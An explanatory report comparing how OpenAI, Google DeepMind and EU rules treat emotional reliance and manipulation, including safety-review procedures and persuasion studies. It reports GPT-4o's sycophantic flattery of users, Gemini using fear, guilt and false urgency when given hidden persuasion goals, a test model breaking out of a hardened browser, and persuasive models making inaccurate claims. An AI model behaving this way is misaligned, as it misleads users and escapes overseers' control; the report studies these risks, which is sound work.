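These scores all come from conversations that OpenAI selected or designed to be hard. In March 2026, the company also tried to estimate how a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would behave in everyday use. It took people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a different final reply to each. An automated system then labelled the replies that broke OpenAI's policies.

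Using this method, OpenAI estimated that 99.9904% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies would comply with its policy on emotional reliance, even without ChatGPT's other safeguards. That is about one violation in 10,000 replies, compared with about one in 6,000 for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

One violation in 10,000 replies could still mean that the model often fails when attachment does come up. Most replies presumably deal with things like homework, recipes and computer code, where it rarely does, and in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that only about three messages in 10,000 showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The two estimates can't be combined into an exact failure rate, because they cover different periods and models, and a reply can encourage attachment before the user shows any sign of it.

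OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot and used it mainly to look for large deteriorations. It later checked the method by simulating use of GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's behaviour in real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer behaviour. Violations of the emotional reliance policy are rare, so the estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking may be less accurate than that.

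### Teenagers and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate test results for users under 18. Its rules for teenagers are stricter than those for adults. For example, it trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. On these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance and Luna scored 0.927, while the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.937. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new and older models. The scores are lower than those for adults, but OpenAI uses a different test and a higher standard for teenagers, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT treats them worse.

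OpenAI still reported on emotional reliance, at least for teenagers, when it released its most capable model in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including emotional reliance, although the largest gains were in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI's main score, now called the "safe completion rate", covers what a model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI says Astra matched or beat Sol across all its safety evaluations. It also says its models should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them.

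OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of the most important facts about Astra's safety, focuses on cyberattacks, attempts to get around the safeguards, and the risk that the model acts against instructions. It notes that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently, but it doesn't mention emotional reliance by name.

### Dependence that develops over months

The test examines only what the model writes, but emotional reliance harms people's lives outside the chat. Suppose a man talks to ChatGPT for four hours every night. Whenever he says he prefers it to his friends, it replies kindly and encourages him to see them. The grader would pass every reply, but six months later he may have stopped seeing his friends anyway. Another user might receive a reply that clearly breaks the policy and be unaffected by it.

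Simulated users only partly address this problem. They extend the test from a single reply to a long conversation, which can reveal a model that gives in after an hour of pressure. But a simulated user has no friendships that could suffer, and the test doesn't measure anything after the conversation ends. To find out whether a model makes people more dependent, researchers would have to follow real users over weeks or months and ask about the rest of their lives. A high score would be reassuring if bad replies were the main cause of dependence, but the test can't establish whether they are. People might equally become dependent because the chatbot is pleasant and always available, in which case they could come to rely too much on a model that follows every rule.

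OpenAI can track some other risks from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. If someone hints at suicide on Monday and asks an apparently innocent question about medicines on Thursday, a note from Monday can help ChatGPT recognise the risk. OpenAI reports that with these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant's performance improved by 39% in difficult tests on suicide and self-harm that ran across several conversations.

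The same idea could help with emotional reliance, since conversations that look harmless individually may be worrying together. But OpenAI would have to keep notes on the private lives of people who are in no immediate danger. For now, it creates the summaries only in rare, high-risk situations, keeps them for a limited time, and uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but it does not mention emotional reliance.

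## What changes inside a company when a harm moves from one regime to the other?

OpenAI publishes its models' emotional reliance scores but has said little about what happens when a score is bad. Its rules for biology and cybersecurity are much more detailed. The table compares the procedure in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI describes it, with what it has published about its baseline test for emotional reliance.

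| Step | Preparedness Framework | Emotional reliance test |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | A new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not covered by existing safeguards | A new model release |
| What evaluators look for | The most the model can do, with refusals almost eliminated and the best available tools | How the model usually behaves in difficult conversations |
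| Who reviews the result | The Safety Advisory Group, then OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee | OpenAI's pre-release safety review; no named reviewer |
| What must happen before release | At High, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk; at Critical, they must also do so during development | OpenAI promises to consider behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, but gives no minimum score |
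| What OpenAI publishes | The tests, the reasons for the release decision and, above High, the safeguards | A score in the system card, sometimes with a comment on a decline |
| Whether competitors' conduct can relax the rule | Yes, under published conditions | No published rule |

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and powerful agents that only its staff use. It covers a smaller update only if the model becomes unexpectedly more capable, or if a change in how people can use it makes earlier safety reports out of date. An update that gives ChatGPT a warmer personality would normally fall outside the framework, even if hundreds of millions of people receive that update. OpenAI has run the emotional reliance test on updates as small as the revisions to GPT-5.5 Instant.

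OpenAI's rule on competitors allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and much weaker safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent less harm, because a terrorist could get the same help elsewhere. Before lowering them, the company must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and this requires no announcement.

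OpenAI has no equivalent rule for emotional reliance, and no published minimum for such a rule to relax. If a rival began to win users with a chatbot that encouraged more reliance, OpenAI could accept a worse score from its own model without explaining why.

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, which are the three Tracked Categories, and that these leaders all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The spokesperson did not mention anyone responsible for persuasion or emotional reliance, but the question was about catastrophic risk.

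### A model that crosses the High threshold in biology

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is much better at laboratory work than its predecessors. Before running the automated tests, staff set the scores that would suggest the model had reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which in this case asks for a laboratory study. Novices do far better with the model's help than without it, so the group concludes that the model has reached the High threshold.

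Staff then write a Safeguards Report. For each way someone could use the released model to make a weapon, they choose safeguards and set a standard the safeguards must meet. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous answers might have to stop a certain share of attempts by expert testers. The report also covers the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence.

If the group is not satisfied, it can recommend a more limited release. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

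That phrase leaves a lot to judgement, and the framework contains no figure for how much risk is acceptable. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without waiting for its advice. The leadership could therefore release a model that its advisers considered unsafe. But the advisers' reasoning would be on record inside the company, any employee could report a suspected violation, and the board could reverse the decision.

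The procedure is lighter for later models, because OpenAI can reuse safeguards it has already assessed. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as High in biology, as it had GPT-5, and kept the safeguards it had built for the earlier model. The system card covers this in one short paragraph.

### A model whose emotional reliance score falls

Suppose a new chat model scores 0.90 for emotional reliance, while its predecessor scored 0.976, the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in October 2025. The share of bad replies has roughly quadrupled, from 2.4% to 10%. With 1,000 test conversations, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about two percentage points, so the drop in score is probably real, provided staff ran both models on the same version of the test.

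OpenAI has documented only the beginning of this case. It runs the test on new models, and if the results fall short, staff retrain the model or change the product and test again.

OpenAI has not said how far a score must fall before someone has to act, or who would have to act. It has not promised to fix the problem before release, set a deadline for fixing it afterwards, or committed to explaining a decision to release the model anyway. Neither the October announcement nor the GPT-5.1 system card contains a minimum score, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one elsewhere. It may have internal rules for all of this, but outsiders could not tell if it broke them.

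The GPT-5.1 release gives some idea of what would happen. OpenAI released both models despite their lower scores and planned to keep measuring live use before deciding whether to add further protections, such as sending some conversations to safer models.

One of those models, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored only 0.785. If OpenAI had a minimum score for this test in November 2025, either the minimum was 0.785 or lower, or the company was willing to waive it. A score of 0.90 alone would probably not have stopped a release, although a fall of nearly eight points might have caused more concern than GPT-5.1 Instant's four-point fall.

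For manipulation, the procedure is even less complete. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but staff judge this partly by graded risk levels, which manipulation doesn't have. The document sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, and its definition includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Without graded levels, the lower bar makes little practical difference to manipulation. The document does not mention emotional reliance.

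### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had one serious failure with a model's behaviour before it added the emotional reliance test. On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

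OpenAI thought the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward during training. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so these ratings can teach a model to agree too much. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message gives the model standing instructions and is separate from its training, so both explanations could be true.

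OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

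OpenAI had to choose between its testers' unease and the favourable numbers. It chose the numbers and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

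The Preparedness Framework would probably not have prevented any of this. The update changed the model's personality without making it dangerously capable, so the framework would not normally have required a review. Even the persuasion scale that OpenAI had just abolished would have been a poor test, because this model's fault was agreeing too readily with what people already thought.

### What became of OpenAI's promise

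On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when trials with users looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT.

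Some of this has happened. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its baseline tests within six months, so anyone can now see a decline that the company might once have learned about only from complaints.

Evidence that such a decline can stop a launch is harder to find. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking with a worse test score but better results in a trial with users, a situation close to the one it had described in May. It later released GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol after similar declines in test scores.

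These releases did not necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI had said it would consider behaviour problems as blocking concerns, not that every decline would block a launch. Its trials had also improved. In April 2025 it had looked mainly at whether users liked the model, but by November it was counting replies that encouraged unhealthy attachment. This count is much better evidence than user approval, because a user might give such a reply a thumbs-up.

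OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it blocked any chat model because of emotional reliance. It may have delayed or retrained some models privately, but outsiders would see only the improved version, so they can't tell whether the promise has ever changed a decision.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI was much more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's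 framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, which did not seem strong enough to stop a launch, whereas doubt was enough to stop work on Astra while that model was still in development.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to place Astra at the Critical level. In one test, the model found two previously unknown security flaws and used them in an attack. In others, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release but restricted the most advanced cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have them at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer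 systems.

The safeguards also affect ordinary users. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In August, it estimated that monitoring its models in research added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. OpenAI has not announced anything comparable for emotional reliance, such as withholding a new chat model from most users until its score on emotional reliance improves.

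But Astra is an imperfect example of a company following its own rules. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It stopped some work and continued the rest under new controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the required standard, but it had not published the standard in advance, so outsiders can't check whether the model met it. Part of the delay also came from the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra but led OpenAI to pause some of Astra's training for two weeks.

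OpenAI has since made more of its decisions depend on how models behave. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards would take more time, and models must now pass a safety review before internal use and another before public release. OpenAI says these reviews depend partly on evidence that the model behaves as intended, and that the Safety Advisory Group may take part. The company can therefore hold back a model because of how it tends to behave, although so far it has described this mainly as a way to stop models from escaping their controls or acting without permission.

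Outside reviewers have a similar focus. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its internal models and systems. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. None of the planned work is specifically about users' attachment to ChatGPT. Transluce could in principle raise the subject, since it will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

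### Faster action or firmer rules

The GPT-4o episode can be read as an argument for product safety. OpenAI recognised the problem two days after the rollout finished and had restored the old model about two days after that. It did not have to show that thousands of people might die, or wait for a committee to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. Product-safety tests can also cover minor updates and small models that could not help anyone build a weapon.

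Users helped notice the problem, because millions of people can see when a chatbot is flattering them. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened.

But OpenAI acted quickly only after it had released the model, so its users were in effect part of the test. Finding problems this way would work less well for emotional reliance, because someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may not blame ChatGPT and may even rate it highly.

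The strongest reason to prefer the framework is that it limits what OpenAI can do when a popular model gets a bad result. Users liked the new GPT-4o in the trial, and that helped persuade the company to ignore its testers. Users might also like a model that encourages attachment, so it too could do well in trials. If OpenAI had to show before release that it had dealt with the problem, favourable ratings would carry less weight.

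This protection applies only to the risks on OpenAI's list, which no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI can also revise the framework, subject to any legal duty to follow what it has published. But the company could set a fixed consequence for a bad emotional reliance score without calling emotional reliance a catastrophic risk. It could publish a minimum score and name the person who can approve an exception.

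## Why do Google DeepMind and the EU count manipulation among severe risks?

Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* contrasted the two decisions. The EU had already named manipulation as a severe risk in its code of practice that July.

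The disagreement is probably about which harms count as severe. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. Google DeepMind and the EU also consider harm to society, such as damage to a country's democracy. Most of the dangers that OpenAI once linked to persuasion were of this kind.

### The wording of Google's threshold

A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google defines "additional" in a footnote as relative to a world without generative AI.

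The threshold requires people to interact with the model, so it excludes misleading posts written with the model's help, however effective they are. It could cover a network of chatbots that argued with voters one by one. OpenAI's document for regulators, by contrast, mainly describes coordinated campaigns.

Google's framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. The best guide to them is Google's research, which has covered public policy, finance and health. The framework also contains no figure for severe harm, so outsiders can't tell whether a stolen regional election or a run on a single bank would count as severe.

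Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say the threshold builds on DeepMind's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. That research separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation always does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and outcome harm is any harm that follows from the decision. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outcome harms can be economic, physical, psychological or societal, and that the framework covers only these. A chatbot that invents statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting therefore causes process harm, which the framework doesn't cover.

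### What happens when a model reaches it

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses it more closely and plans a response, so that staff have time to prepare before a later model reaches the level itself.

Once a model reaches the manipulation level, staff must develop safeguards and write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable. The safeguards could include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users' identities and suspending accounts. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model outside the company. The body can consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection, as OpenAI does for biology and cybersecurity.

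Google also recommends a level of security against theft of the model, because a thief could remove its safeguards. In September 2025 it recommended level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google raised this to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. The added protections include background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats, and checks for tampering with training data. Google made the same change for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

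Google gives two reasons not to demand costlier security for manipulation: the harm would develop relatively slowly, and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. These reasons resemble OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which Mowshowitz thought was the technical reason OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google uses them to limit the cost of protection, but under OpenAI's criteria they could keep a risk off the list of tracked risks.

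Google's approach seems better on this point. A slow harm leaves more time to react, but only if somebody is measuring it. A company can choose cheaper safeguards for a slower risk and still measure it.

### Why Google calls it "exploratory"

Version 3.1 kept the threshold's wording and the "exploratory" label. Google says research into manipulation as a severe risk is still "nascent" and that it may substantially change both the threshold and its assessment of the risk.

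Although Google labels its manipulation threshold exploratory, a model that reached it would go through the same review as one that reached the cyber threshold. In version 3.0, Google also called its misalignment thresholds exploratory, but it set no rules for when that risk would be acceptable. It had such rules for manipulation, and still does. Google has since reorganised its approach to misalignment, so manipulation is now the only area with the exploratory label.

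The main addition in version 3.1 of Google's framework was Tracked Capability Levels, which cover risks that are significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and another for models that might evade human oversight, but none for manipulation. It may add more. For now, a model whose manipulation could do significant but not severe harm falls below every threshold in the framework, so Google's ordinary safety practices have to deal with it.

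### The March 2026 study

When Google added the threshold, a DeepMind representative said the company had developed new tests with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests in full. It reports nine experiments on how Gemini 3 Pro influenced 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

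Each participant considered one question about public policy, finance or health. In the finance experiments, people thought they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. After learning more about the funds, they divided the money again and decided whether to invest a small real bonus in their chosen strategy. In the health experiments, people compared two invented food supplements, and in the policy experiments they gave their views on a national issue.

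The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- No AI: people read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- No explicit instruction to manipulate: people talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund. The researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
- Explicit instruction: Gemini had a hidden goal and orders to use specific manipulative techniques to achieve it.

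Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, the researchers measured whether participants had become more convinced of a view they already held or had switched sides. They also gave participants two chances to act. One usually cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. In the other, participants could donate their bonus, invest it or spend it on a trial of a supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the causes, funds and supplements were fictitious.

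The table gives the statistically significant differences, with all three countries combined.

| Topic | Stronger belief | Switched sides | Free action | Use of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | None |
| Finance | Both AI conditions beat the cards; explicit instruction did best | Both AI conditions beat the cards | None | Both AI conditions beat the cards |
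| Health | AI without explicit instruction did worse than the cards | Explicit instruction beat both other conditions | None | None |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The health result may be partly due to the cards Gemini was compared with, which looked like reviews from other consumers and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and Akbulut and colleagues think its safety training might explain this.

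Results also differed between countries on every measure and every topic. Indian participants differed most from the other two groups. On policy and health, they were more likely to take the actions the model encouraged, even though they were less likely to become more convinced. Measuring only beliefs would not have revealed this effect on behavior.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) from how often it uses manipulative techniques (propensity). They measured propensity by having another AI model search Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions.

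Gemini used at least one of these manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when explicitly instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive people.

But using more than three times as many manipulative replies did not make Gemini significantly more effective on policy. Some techniques may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so if it disparaged other groups or made them distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Gemini might, for instance, have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

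This result matters for both kinds of safety regime because a baseline test that counts manipulative replies can't show how much influence a model has. A company could train away most of a model's appeals to fear and guilt without reducing the number of minds it changes. The test is still worth running because it can show whether a model treats people unfairly.

It also raises doubts about what the efficacy test measures. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as an accurate fact about a fund. Since Gemini did about as well on policy with far fewer manipulative replies, much of its advantage over the cards may have come from ordinary argument, or from people being able to ask it questions.

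### Could a study like this show that a model has reached the threshold?

The study can show that a model influences people more than written material does, and whether a new model does so more than an old one. It can't show harm as severe as the threshold requires, because the researchers could not ethically cause real harm. They gave participants small stakes, such as a $3 bonus, and corrected any false impressions immediately afterwards. King cautions that behaviour in such a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

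A significant result also does not mean that the model changed beliefs substantially. The researchers report efficacy as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 50 of 100 people switched sides after talking to Gemini and 40 of 100 did so after reading the cards, the odds would be 1 and about 0.67, for a ratio of 1.5. That ratio would be the same whether people moved from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale or from 10 to 90. It does not measure whether they still held their new view a month later.

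A low score is not fully reassuring either, because the study covered text conversations with individuals. It did not test highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people or campaigns in which members of a group influence one another, and a determined attacker could use both. Google therefore has to combine such experiments with expert judgement about how influence over individuals could grow into severe harm, and that judgement is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

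The Gemini 3 Pro report from November 2025 illustrates the problem. Google based its decision mainly on efficacy, because the threshold concerns what a malicious user could achieve. It published results for 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but used manipulative techniques more often, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold or come near the alert threshold, but did not state in the report how large an effect would have triggered an alert.

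Four months later, the larger study found that results from one country or topic may not hold elsewhere. The British results alone were therefore a narrow basis for a decision about a model with users around the world, though Google's conclusion could still be right.

Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the summary of the safety report for Google's more recent model of that name. Google says there that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats, and stealth and situational awareness. It does not list manipulation, which suggests that Google still considers that threshold some way off.

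### The EU's broader idea of severity

The EU's AI Act calls the gravest dangers from general-purpose models "systemic risks". METR, a research group that tests such models, paraphrases the idea in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the code of practice. Under that framework, a risk is systemic if it could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

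Developers who sign the code must always assess harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. METR says these four risks stand out because their effects can cascade, a few people can do disproportionate damage, or they are hard to contain. METR describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed either at large numbers of people or at the few who make high-stakes decisions. The methods include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting.

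This description covers a case that counting the people manipulated would miss. Someone might use a model to win a finance minister's trust and talk them into a disastrous decision that could harm the whole country.

The EU and OpenAI differ on which kinds of harm count as severe, as well as on how large the harm must be. OpenAI's definition covers only casualties and financial losses, so it would probably exclude a foreign government's use of chatbots to swing an election. The EU's would probably include it, because such interference threatens fundamental rights and society at large. Google's threshold could also cover it, since the company lists damage to democracy among the possible outcomes of manipulation.

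This breadth makes the EU's approach less precise. Thousands of deaths is a crude standard, but people can usually agree on whether a scenario meets it, whereas they might never agree on how much distortion of public opinion amounts to large-scale harm to society.

Developers who sign the code still have to turn that idea into something they can test. They define levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. METR offers sample levels for most of these dangers. A model reaches its cyber level, for example, if it can solve half of a set of hacking problems that would each take a typical expert eight hours. For manipulation, METR only notes that the developer should define a measurable level. OpenAI's document for regulators has no graded levels for manipulation either, and Google has one exploratory level without a number. Companies are required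 to assess manipulation, but there is not yet an agreed way to measure it.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Other developers have also disagreed about where manipulation belongs. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Meta's framework of February 2025 set thresholds only for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. Both companies revise these policies, so these positions may be out of date.

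xAI's approach is closer to Google's. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation under the company's frontier framework, together with cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Whether either text covers emotional reliance

Google's manipulation threshold does not cover emotional reliance by itself. Google places manipulation under misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who exploit a model's capabilities. When someone gradually gives up their friends for a chatbot, there may be no threat actor involved. The threshold would become relevant if a criminal network ran thousands of affectionate chatbots and used people's attachment to manipulate them into handing over their savings.

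A harder case is a company whose only instruction to its chatbot is to keep customers subscribed. The March 2026 study suggests that a model with a goal may use guilt or fear without being told to. But it's unclear whether Google would call an ordinary business a threat actor. The framework's section on misalignment doesn't cover this case, since it concerns models that undermine human control or speed up AI research.

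Google's research has not yet covered the situations where emotional reliance is most likely to develop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future studies of manipulation could examine mental health, companionship and romance. According to King, DeepMind is also considering how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

The EU's description of manipulation has a similar limit. "Strategic distortion" implies that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim, and emotional reliance can develop without one. But under the code, developers should also look for systemic risks beyond the four they must always assess. METR's version lists threats to public health, the number of people who use a model, and whether the risk comes from the model's advanced capabilities as things to consider.

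A developer could therefore add emotional reliance to its own list if it had evidence of large-scale harm. Showing that many users are attached to a chatbot would not be enough, since attachment does not always damage their health or relationships. The developer might also struggle to show that advanced capabilities cause the harm, because a fairly simple chatbot can be patient, flattering and available all night.

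## How large are the harms, as far as studies show?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on chatbot persuasion with tens of thousands of participants, so they can be confident that talking to a chatbot changes opinions. They know much less about whether those changes harm anyone. Researchers who study emotional reliance have found people who are lonely, dependent or distressed, but they can rarely show that a chatbot was the cause.

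### How far a conversation can shift an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, in areas such as housing, immigration and tax. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

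The average shift across everything tested was 9.4 points, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o produced a shift of 11.8 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

The models persuaded people mainly with information. Of eight strategies, offering facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is only partly reassuring about the risk of AI exploiting personal data to persuade people, because the models had only a few facts about each person, far less than a chatbot can collect over months of private conversation.

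Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers refined them after initial training mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the most powerful models therefore won't stop a determined campaigner, who can build a persuasive chatbot from a much weaker model.

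The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An automated checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

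The false claims don't seem to be what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's study, extra manipulative replies brought no significant gain on policy questions. A model that has to produce a lot of claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

As in DeepMind's study, these numbers measure persuasion, not manipulation. The average gives equal weight to people persuaded by something true and people persuaded by an invented statistic.

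### Chatbots against champion debaters

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models by the kind of human persuader they could equal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison directly. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with either a human persuader or one of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions on UK policy, compared with a neutral chat, and how many more points the AI shifted them.

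| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
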